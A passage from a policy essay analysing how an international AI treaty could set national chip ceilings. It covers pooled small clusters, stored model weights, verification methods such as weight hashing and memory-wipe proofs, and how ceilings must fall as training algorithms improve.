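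MIRI thinks such an operation would probably be discovered. It would involve tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians visiting them could report it. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence leading to the rest. This argument is convincing for a frontier-scale run, but less so for a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would need far less hardware and far fewer people. The cost estimate is also provisional, because the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried.

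Another way to deal with pooling is to assume it when choosing the limit. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest making unregulated clusters so small that even a large number of them together could not feasibly complete a dangerous run. Negotiators would need an estimate of how much speed the sites lose by working together. In the terms used here, the rule is:

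chips per site = chips that could finish the run in the chosen time ÷ (number of sites × share of speed kept)

For an endpoint of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a period of one year, the first quantity is 16,000 H100e, as in the last row of the previous table. The national example gave 40,000 H100e because it assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Sites working together | Share of speed kept | Limit per site (H100e) |
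|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 16,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 320 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 16 |

*Illustration only: invented numbers of sites and losses, other inputs as in the previous table.*

With these inputs, a limit of 16 chips per site gives a year of protection against 1,000 pooled sites, even if they lose no speed. But for an endpoint of 10²⁴ FLOP, 32 chips, or two full sites, could finish in a year. The MIRI limit therefore can't guarantee a year against pooled sites at the draft's own threshold unless the speed losses are severe.

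The number of sites is the least reliable input because a state can always open more, but it can't use more chips than it has outside monitored facilities. If it has fewer than 16,000 of these, they can't finish the larger run in under a year, whether they are in one hall or a thousand offices. The parties could therefore set a separate limit on the total number of unmonitored chips in a country. The size of each site would then matter mainly because it affects how easily inspectors could find the site and how much trouble the rules caused small users.

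Even that ceiling covers only secret runs. In an open breach, the state could also use its monitored chips, so the time available would depend on the country's total computing power.

Future chips might enforce a cluster limit themselves. In the design from Petrie and colleagues, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof case with a small security processor that controls its communications. Opening the case would permanently disable the chip. By default, the chip can exchange data with other chips only very slowly. To form a cluster, the user lists the chips to include. Their security processors confirm that they all have the same list and that the chips' combined computing speed is under the limit, then allow fast connections within the group.

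This would make pooling much less efficient and, unlike ordinary monitoring, would keep working after inspectors had left. It would therefore add some breakout time even in an open breach, provided the state could not defeat the protection. Petrie and colleagues expect development to take several years and were unsure how secure the result would be. The design also assumes that the parts of an AI system need fast connections with one another, and Petrie and colleagues say some systems will not.

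Existing chips have no such processor. Petrie and colleagues point out that if enough uncontrolled chips are already available for anyone to build a cluster of a given size, limiting new chips to smaller clusters achieves little. Existing chips therefore have to be counted before a strict cluster limit can be very useful.

Scher and colleagues would require countries to locate and register every cluster above 16 H100e within 120 days. They expect few chips to remain unregistered after that, and would have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100e. Their draft does not limit how many chips may stay unregistered, but it lets the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, cap annual AI chip production so that no country can stockpile chips that would shorten a later breakout.

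## Counting stored model weights

The ceiling of 40,000 H100e assumes that a state in breakout begins with an untrained model. Any country with a serious AI industry would begin with a trained one, so it would already have done part of the training, just as a country with low-enriched uranium has already done part of the enrichment. The 300 kg of low-enriched gas that Iran was allowed to keep would have saved it almost a fifth of the enrichment for one bomb. A strong saved model could save a state a much larger share of the training.

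### How a saved model lowers the ceiling

To allow for the head start, negotiators subtract it from the endpoint before they divide:

ceiling = (endpoint compute − useful compute in the stored weights) ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × time left for training)

*Useful compute* is the part of the model's original training that the state would otherwise have to do during the breakout. Suppose a country has a model whose useful compute is 80% of the stand-in endpoint of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 8,000 chips, it could do the remaining 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If it kept 40,000 chips, it would finish in about ten weeks.

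| Share of the endpoint that the weights supply | Ceiling for a one-year warning period (H100e) | Breakout time with 40,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 1 year |
| 15% | 34,000 | 10 months |
| 50% | 20,000 | 6 months |
| 80% | 8,000 | 73 days |
| 90% | 4,000 | 37 days |
| 99% | 400 | under 4 days |

*Illustration only: invented shares, other inputs as in the main example.*

An error of the same size shortens the breakout time more when the share is higher. If negotiators assume 10% and the true share is 20%, the state finishes about six weeks early, but if they assume 80% and the true share is 90%, it finishes six months early.

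At 100%, a limit on chips gives no warning, however low it is. xAI would already be there if Grok 4, the stand-in for the endpoint, were the forbidden model. A real agreement would need an endpoint that no existing model has reached. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before any model reaches that endpoint, because once a model is dangerous simply to run, they have to control the running of models as well as training, which is more invasive.

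Existing models lower the chip ceiling by a larger proportion when reaching the dangerous endpoint takes less computation. If the true endpoint is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a model the size of Grok 4 supplies about a tenth of it, and the ceiling falls from 400,000 chips to 360,000. If the endpoint is 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same model lowers the ceiling from about 48,000 chips to 8,000.

### Why the share is hard to estimate

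A FLOP total measures the compute used to train a model, which may differ from the compute the model would save someone building another. The forbidden model might need a larger network or a different design, in which case the state couldn't simply continue training from the old weights. Better training methods also reduce the savings. If engineers could now reproduce an old model with a third of its original compute, keeping the weights saves them only that third.

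Commercial developers often build on one another's models, which gives some evidence about the share of a model's compute that existing weights supply. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot had released openly, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. Cursor attributes 85% of the model's compute to its additional training, so the Kimi weights supplied about 15%. At that share, the ceiling would fall from 40,000 chips to 34,000.

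This figure is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from promotional text and mostly reflects how much further Cursor chose to train the model. If Cursor had stopped much earlier, the compute behind the same weights would have made up most of the total. For a treaty, the relevant share depends on how far the best existing model is from the forbidden one, which is again uncertain because the endpoint is unknown.

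Cursor's experience shows that further training can be a large project in itself. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained an earlier model from the same weights. Cursor first continued the original style of training on a large collection of data, mostly code. It then extended the length of text the model could handle and briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks. Next, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. In an experiment on a smaller model, Cursor tried three amounts of the continued training and found that the benefits carried over into the reinforcement learning.

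Cursor is training its next model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute. This suggests that old weights eventually stop being worth building on. But Cursor and its partner SpaceXAI have a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100s, so they have much less reason to save compute than a state with 40,000.

Stored models can also help a state that doesn't build on their weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose fine-tuning examples were made mainly by using two existing models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to invent tasks and attempt to solve them. The subtraction in the formula does not account for this help, because the old weights are not part of the new model. A state could also generate such data before a breakout, while running an existing model is still legal, and store it.

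A new technique could raise the value of every stored model at once. Scher and colleagues worry particularly about discoveries that make much better use of fine-tuning or of the computing done when a model runs, because these might come with little warning. A country that had kept its old models could then be much closer to the endpoint than it was when the parties set the ceiling.

The parties could ask their experts how much more training the best existing model would need, instead of estimating the endpoint and the head start separately. They could then set the ceiling from a low percentile of the answers. The experts would still disagree, but they could base their answers on tests of that model.

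### Why inspectors can't weigh weights

States that accept nuclear inspections declare how much material they have and where it is. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that inspectors then check these declarations with measurements on site, examine the layout of the plants and keep them under surveillance. The method works because uranium is a physical substance, so if Iran ships a tonne abroad, it has a tonne less.

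A country that sends its weights abroad can still keep a copy. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, so at one byte each, a full copy would fit on a one-terabyte drive. An official could take the drive home, and if the files were encrypted, an inspector who found the drive couldn't tell what was on it.

Inspectors could verify that a declared copy exists, for instance by having its owner run the model, but not that it is the only copy. If a developer's staff copied a model the week before the treaty took effect, the copying would not appear in records kept afterwards.

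Searching for copies of openly released models is pointless. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they expect the weights of many to be public by the time an agreement begins. A government could order websites to stop offering the files, but it couldn't recall those that people had already downloaded. Every country, including those that never sign, therefore has at least the head start that the best open model provides. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty gives the difficulty of monitoring software as the reason to focus on hardware.

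### Allowing old models but capping further training

The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models but limits further training. It counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as *post-training*, or training after the original run, and bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using open models, but they think governments can prevent large modifications. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same cap.

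A developer who wants to use more than 10²² FLOP on an old model must first report the code, data and expected amount of computing. Under the newer draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Under the earlier draft, 30 days without a reply from the treaty's agency counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods, inspectors could check what the chips are doing by auditing activity logs, repeating some of the work on hardware both sides trust, or looking for signs of training in a data centre's power use and network traffic.

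The cap limits how much each training run can add to the head start. A permitted run of 10²³ FLOP adds only 0.02% of the stand-in endpoint, so a developer would need a thousand of them to add 20%. The draft applies the cap to each run separately, so the parties would need a rule that adds up successive runs on the same model. Otherwise, given enough time, a developer could legally do almost any amount of training by splitting it into runs within the cap.

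Small hidden sites are a weakness of the cap, because 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days at the speed MIRI assumes for its cluster limit. Like any limit on training runs, the cap also adds no breakout time if a state openly breaks the treaty, and that state would still have every model it had before the treaty. The ceiling on chips therefore has to take those models into account even if everyone has obeyed the cap.

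### Keeping weights in monitored sites

For models that developers have never released, the parties could require all copies to stay in monitored data centres. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches how this could work between rival governments. Developers would register a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, for every saved version of a model. The hash changes if the weights change, but it doesn't reveal them. Only approved models could run. Devices on the network cables would record hashes of the traffic, and inspectors could later demand a random sample of the original data to check in a sealed facility.

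Cankaya wants a system that works with existing chips, takes weeks or months to deploy, and costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. It also needs guards or cameras to watch who enters the building and which machines they touch, because otherwise somebody could carry a drive out. Cankaya published the design as a working draft to attract criticism, so these are targets that nobody has yet met.

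The hardest technical problem is stopping weights from leaving through the network cables. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Hashes alone wouldn't catch an operator who hid data in the timing of messages or in the technical labels attached to them, so the gateway device they propose would also remove this hidden data. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

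Another method would check which model a chip is using. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a protected part of the chip could hash the weights during training, testing and use to confirm that they belong to the same model. They estimate that this is one to four years away and are unsure whether existing chips can be made secure enough. A matching hash would show that the approved model is running on that chip, but not whether copies exist elsewhere.

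Monitored storage could do a lot to prevent theft and secret transfers, especially of models that developers train after the system is in place. It would help much less against a breakout. Cankaya's design is meant to deter a cheater who wants to stay hidden, but a government that expels the inspectors is no longer hiding, and it would seize the weights along with the chips that run them. Encrypting the files and giving part of the key to another country might help protect stored models, but a model in daily use has to be decrypted in the chips' memory, where the government could copy it.

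### Requiring deletion

A treaty could instead require developers to destroy their most capable models. Inspectors may soon be able to confirm that a particular machine no longer holds one. In the engineering blog post *Memory Wipes*, samdorey describes tests of a method called *proof of secure erasure*. The inspector supplies a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill its entire memory. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A machine that had kept a model would have no room for all the data, so it would fail some of these checks.

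The tests began on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, where the program erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of main memory. From further tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting disks. Disks are much slower to wipe, as filling a one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, and a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk storage could take over 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might shorten this.

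All the storage, including the memory in network switches, has to be wiped at the same time, because an operator could otherwise move the model from one disk to the next ahead of the inspector. A small part of each machine's storage can't be wiped because it holds the software that carries out the wipe. The aim is to keep this part under about a gigabyte, which is far too little for a large model. But a data centre with a thousand such machines would have about a terabyte left over, enough in principle to hide one copy of Kimi K2.5 in pieces.

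Even a perfect wipe shows only that the wiped machines are empty. No test can rule out a copy elsewhere, so inspectors can't tell whether a country has deleted a model or only pretended to. Whistleblowers might expose a fraud, although very few people would need to know about one hidden drive.

Deletion could still be worthwhile for models that nobody uses yet, such as an unfinished frontier model. The public would lose no services, and if the developer is honest, a thief or a later government would have one less model to find. Deleting popular models would take away services that people depend on, for a benefit that other countries couldn't confirm.

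### Assuming that nothing was deleted

The cautious alternative is to calculate the ceiling as though every past model still exists. The parties would identify the strongest model a state could have and subtract its useful compute from the endpoint.

They would also have to decide which models count toward each country's limit. Suppose one country's developers have a closed model that supplies 80% of the endpoint, while its rival has only open models that supply 15%. Separate calculations would allow the leader 8,000 chips and the rival 34,000. The leader would probably refuse those terms. They would also be unsafe, because if the rival stole the better model, it could use its 34,000 chips to finish the forbidden model in less than three months. A single ceiling of 8,000 chips for both countries, based on the strongest model anywhere, would preserve the full year of breakout time even after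 a theft.

Of the four approaches, only this one can support a guaranteed warning period, because it doesn't depend on finding copies of the weights. The others still help. A cap on further training keeps the strongest model from improving after the parties have done the calculation, and monitored storage makes theft harder for countries and groups outside the agreement.

The drawback is that countries can't give up model weights in return for a higher chip limit, as Iran could give up uranium in return for more centrifuges. Even if a country really did destroy its best model, its limit would have to stay at 8,000 chips.

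## Lowering the ceilings as algorithms improve

A ceiling of 40,000 H100e guarantees a year of warning only with the training methods that exist when the parties do the calculation. Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for the forbidden model by a factor g each year. After t years, the endpoint is the original endpoint divided by gᵗ. The ceiling is proportional to the endpoint, so it has to shrink by the same factor:

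ceiling after t years = starting ceiling ÷ gᵗ

If the parties don't lower the ceiling, the breakout time shrinks. After one year, a breakout that would have taken 12 months takes four months if g is 3, two months if g is 6, and about six days if g is 60. All three rates come from published estimates.

| Years after signing | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
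| 1 | 13,000 | 6,700 | 670 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 1,100 | 11 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 185 | under 1 |

*Illustration only: ceilings in H100e that keep the breakout time at one year, other inputs as in the main example.*

The same rule applies to a ceiling that already allows for stored weights, because better methods reduce both the endpoint and the useful compute in the weights. At g = 3, a ceiling of 8,000 chips would fall to about 2,700 after a year.

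### Sizing each ceiling for its last day

Governments can't renegotiate a treaty continuously, so each ceiling stays in force until the next review. A state could time its breakout for the day before that review, when methods have improved the most. With annual reviews and g = 3, a ceiling of 40,000 chips gives a year of warning on the first day and four months on the last. To guarantee a year throughout, the parties have to base each ceiling on the methods they expect by the next review, which makes the first ceiling 13,000 chips.

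Frequent reviews let countries start with more chips.

| Review interval | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36,500 | 34,500 | 28,400 |
| 3 months | 30,400 | 25,600 | 14,400 |
| 6 months | 23,100 | 16,300 | 5,200 |
| 1 year | 13,000 | 6,700 | 670 |

*Illustration only: first ceiling in H100e, for a one-year warning period.*

The ceilings also have to account for the time needed to remove chips. If countries take three months after each annual review to remove their surplus, the old ceiling effectively lasts 15 months, and at g = 3 the first ceiling has to be about 10,000.

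Algorithms may also keep improving during the breakout. If a state could apply every improvement immediately to a run already under way, a breakout planned to take 12 months would take about eight months at g = 3, seven at g = 6 and five at g = 60. This is an extreme case, since engineers can't rebuild a half-trained model around each new idea. A state that had to stick with one method could still wait for a better one before starting. At g = 6, it would finish soonest by waiting almost four months, and the breakout would take 10.6 months including the wait. At g = 3, waiting would save only a day or two. To guarantee 12 months even in the extreme case at g = 3, the parties would have to divide every ceiling by a further 1.8.

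### Where the three rates come from

The threefold rate goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The calculation in that paper starts from a scaling law:

error in predicting text = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that remains however large both become. To measure progress, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year. If a newer model predicts text as well as an older one with more parameters and data, the equation attributes the difference in size to better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

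*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists two similar figures. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025. Another estimate, based on open-model prices with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, was about threefold.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests of AI ability are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, so they combined results from 38 tests and put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

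capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family shares one training recipe, so the differences within it should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

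Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

The highest rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute, which gives a 16- to 60-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed. Unlike the 2024 figure, this estimate includes improvements in post-training.

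Some of the gap may not be real, because newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions, or similar ones, during training. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the work from training to use. That gain still matters for a treaty, since a state in breakout would use it too. But a developer catching up with an existing model can learn from that model's answers, which isn't possible for a forbidden model that doesn't exist yet. For a model beyond the current frontier, 60 is therefore probably too high, while 3 is probably too low because it leaves out post-training. Six is a sensible central figure but not a cautious one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

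If the parties lower their ceilings by a factor of 3 each year but algorithms improve by a factor of 6, the breakout time falls to six months after one year, three months after two and six weeks after three. If they lower the ceilings by a factor of 6 but algorithms improve by a factor of 3, each country has 185 chips after three years when it could safely have had about 1,500, and a breakout would take eight years. The parties therefore have to choose a percentile for g, as they do for the endpoint, and the effect of that choice grows every year.

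### Whether progress is slower for small runs

All of these estimates assume that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, these innovations reduced the compute needed at that scale by less than tenfold. Adding estimates from other research for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to less than a hundredfold, far less than 22,000-fold.

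Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's models. Many language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which process text one word after another, but the Transformer has largely replaced them. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 gives 352-fold. A better rule for balancing model size against data adds another factor of 3.7, and this gain also depends on scale. Together the two changes account for 88% of the improvement the researchers can explain, on a logarithmic scale. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did.

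*Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded the opposite, that changes in how well models scale had contributed almost nothing. It fitted equations to published results, in which better methods and bigger budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Training both designs side by side is a more direct test. But the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation. The analysis also stops at innovations from 2023, so it misses the newer reasoning models.

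If the finding is right, the later reductions would slow more than the early ones. At g = 3, the stand-in endpoint is still almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. That is over a thousand times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so a state in breakout could still use methods that work best in large runs. The slowdown would matter once the endpoint had fallen to a run size that a small group could afford.

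The ceilings would eventually stop falling in an extreme case, where better algorithms can't reduce the compute needed below some minimum. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models of capability C, algorithm quality A and training compute T. In the usual model, C = A × T, so a state can always make up for less compute with better algorithms. In the second, C = min(A, T) × T, so once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing. Under the second model, reaching capability C always takes at least √C of compute, and the parties would never have to lower the ceiling below the matching number of chips.

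The paper also offers a less reassuring explanation of the experimental results. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers kept giving them more compute. Under a treaty that made compute scarce, they might look for methods that suit small runs instead. The past advantage of large runs would then be a poor guide to what happens under a ceiling, so negotiators shouldn't count on a floor.

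### Whether a ceiling slows research

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a ceiling might slow the progress that makes lower ceilings necessary. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All were innovations in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware used.

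Many discoveries needed little computation. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them in 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers only had to check that they ran. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

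Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap. About half would have been possible with a limit of eight H100s, and about half with a limit on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Under the illustrative ceiling, a country could give eight H100s to each of 5,000 research groups.

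However, the requirements are growing. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total computation used rose about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of reductions at g = 3, a country would have 1,500 chips, enough for one such project at a time.

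This trend may reflect how much computing power researchers had more than how much they needed. With fewer chips they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so the count of excluded innovations probably exaggerates the effect of a cap. But the published papers leave out failed attempts and much of the later work confirming that a method still works in large models. Barnett also had no data on closed models or post-training.

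Gundlach and colleagues expect a larger slowdown. They argue that the most valuable methods can look unimpressive in small experiments, so a limit on compute would make them harder to recognise as well as to use. The Transformer supports both views. It accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gains in their analysis, yet its inventors needed very little compute to develop it. Under a ceiling, researchers might well invent the next such method without learning how good it is. A state could then try it in a large run for the first time during a breakout, when every chip in the country is available. The parties should therefore plan for the rates of progress measured before the treaty, and slow the reductions only once they have evidence that progress has slowed.

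### Restricting the research itself

Chip limits alone would let research continue, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They are concerned about both the steady threefold improvement each year and sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size would cut a 12-month breakout time to seven weeks, possibly before the other parties knew about the discovery. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip limits would hardly matter.

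A successful ban would make the ceilings much less restrictive. If it lowered g from 3 to 1.5, the ceiling after three years would be about 12,000 chips instead of 1,500.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", and they would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Under their draft, any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence of forbidden research. The draft also calls for interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which makes restricting it more practical than it sounds.

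In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that some restrictions would be necessary for any halt lasting more than a few months, but describes several ways they could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state might keep inspectors out of its classified laboratories, and its rivals then couldn't confirm that it was complying there, even if it was. Tracking human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

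Deciding what the ban should cover is another problem. Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. If so, a ban on new model designs would not cover the main source of improvement. The MIRI draft does include selecting and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models, but companies also clean and organise data for many harmless purposes. Inspectors would find it hard to tell which work might help to train a forbidden model.

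A research ban also offers no protection once a state has openly broken the treaty, because that state can then put its researchers to work on anything. Before then, the ban slows the improvement in methods, so the parties could use a lower g to calculate the ceilings if they trusted it. But if a state secretly broke the ban, those ceilings would be too high.

### Three ways to revise the ceilings

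The simplest procedure is to write a schedule into the treaty, for example cutting the ceiling to a third of its previous level every year. Nobody has to vote on each cut, and companies can plan ahead. Iran's centrifuge plan also set future limits years in advance. The weakness is that negotiators have to choose g at the start, when they know least about how the treaty will affect research.

A technical body could instead set each new ceiling based on the latest evidence. The MIRI draft gives such a body power over training thresholds and cluster limits, though it contains no national ceilings. The body's Director-General can change these limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto it. This suits training runs, because developers can stop a run today and restart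 it next month. It would work badly for chips, because a country that destroyed them in the first month couldn't recover them after a veto. The body could order countries to keep their surplus chips in sealed storage while the council decided.

The veto also favours the higher limit. If one member blocks a reduction, the old ceiling returns, even though better methods have made it unsafe. The parties could reverse this rule for reductions, so that a reduction takes effect unless every council member agrees to cancel it.

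A third procedure bases the change on a yearly test. Inspectors could train a model to a fixed score using the best methods they knew, and measure how much compute it took. If the figure had halved since the last test, the ceiling would halve too. The ceiling would then depend on a measurement instead of a disputed forecast, but inspectors can only test methods they know about, so a state with a secret improvement would keep too many chips. Researchers who wanted to keep their chips would also have a reason to hold back improvements until after the test.

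Tracking the capabilities of new models could give an earlier warning. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months by placing models on a single capability scale. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further. A treaty shouldn't automatically require countries to destroy half their chips in response to one. A ban on frontier training would also leave few new models to track.

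*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is the closest study of how to change an AI agreement over time, but it deals with raising limits. It recommends a five-year first term, during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax a limit on training compute. The parties would then have to agree to the organisation's conditions, or could extend the agreement for two more years. Finke notes that better data and algorithms can improve training under such a limit, but proposes no reductions to compensate. If a national ceiling on chips stayed fixed for those five years and g = 3, a one-year breakout time would shrink to a day and a half.

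Finke also considers a council of experts, but warns that governments might disagree with its judgement of the risks and see the council as a threat to their sovereignty. This objection is stronger when the council can take chips away. The best approach would probably combine a cautious default schedule, a technical body that can speed it up, and a unanimous vote to slow it down. Countries could then be sure that ceilings would fall at least as fast as they had agreed, because any party that doubted new evidence of slower progress could veto a slowdown.

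### Why countries may resist

A country that accepts the schedule agrees to give up most of its remaining chips every year, with no final level at which the reductions stop. The first cut, from 40,000 chips to 13,000, would remove hardware worth over $800 million at 2025 prices. Earlier arms treaties also required large reductions, but only to a level fixed in advance. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and START made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

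Countries would find it easier to accept storing surplus chips under seal than destroying them, but storage wouldn't keep them under the ceiling for long, because stored chips still count partly toward it. They would therefore have to destroy most of the surplus or send it abroad permanently, and they couldn't reverse this if algorithms turned out to improve slowly.

A falling ceiling is also unusually easy to violate, because a country can exceed it just by keeping chips it already has, whereas exceeding a fixed limit means acquiring more. If a country keeps its old stock for six months past the deadline, a 12-month breakout time falls to about seven months at g = 3. Its government could blame a shortage of recycling plants or a dispute over the measurements. Other governments would have to decide whether the delay was a breakout, and an honest country with a slow bureaucracy might look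 the same as a dishonest one.

Service to the public may shrink by less than the number of chips, because better methods also make models cheaper to run. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use a ninefold annual fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality, the slowest of the estimates they considered. They attribute a factor of 1.4 to better hardware, which leaves a factor of about 6.4 for everything else. If 40,000 chips serve 23 million people, as OpenAI's ratio suggests, a third as many chips could serve about 49 million people a year later with the same quality of service. If the number of chips were instead cut sixfold (g = 6), the number of people served would stay close to 23 million, and if it were cut sixtyfold (g = 60), they could serve about 2.5 million.

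That calculation uses prices to measure efficiency, but competition may also have lowered prices. It also depends on research that the treaty may try to stop. Still, it gives negotiators a reasonable answer to the claim that falling ceilings must make today's services disappear. People would lose the better services they could have had with more chips, and users in countries outside the agreement might still get those.

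Starting from a high ceiling only delays the problem. At g = 3, the ceiling for a model of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would fall within two years from about 16 million H100e to about 1.8 million, roughly what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. At g = 6, it would fall to about 440,000 in the same period.

### When compute limits stop working

The reduction rule also tells the parties how long they have before the ceiling reaches any given number of chips:

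years left = log(starting ceiling ÷ number of chips) ÷ log(g)

| Starting ceiling | Falls to | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1,000 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 40,000 | 16 | 7.1 years | 4.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 40,000 | 1 | 9.6 years | 5.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 million | 1,000 | 8.8 years | 5.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 16 million | 1 | 15.1 years | 9.3 years | 4.1 years |

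*Illustration only: one-year warning period, constant rate of progress.*

A ceiling stops being useful well before it reaches one chip. If a country could hide 1,000 H100e from inspectors, the guarantee would fail after 3.4 years at g = 3, even if the country had handed over every chip it declared. If better inspections reduced the amount it could hide to 100 H100e, the guarantee would last about two years longer at g = 3, but only seven months longer at g = 60.

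Limits on small sites become impractical sooner. Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster inspectors have to monitor also shrinks threefold a year. Their limit of 16 H100e would have to drop to five after one year and to one after two. By the third year, a single H100 in an office would exceed the limit. They expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if progress continues, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett regards limits on compute as probably unworkable once one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

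Extrapolating that far may exaggerate how soon this happens. A large model might not fit in the memory of one chip, however few FLOP its training requires. If progress is slower for small runs, as the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest, the last few reductions could take much longer than the first.

*Meek Models* predicts that developers with small budgets will nevertheless become more competitive. It compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The rich developer pulls ahead at first, but each further increase in compute reduces a model's errors by less. The gap between their models is widest after about three years by the paper's formula, and then closes.

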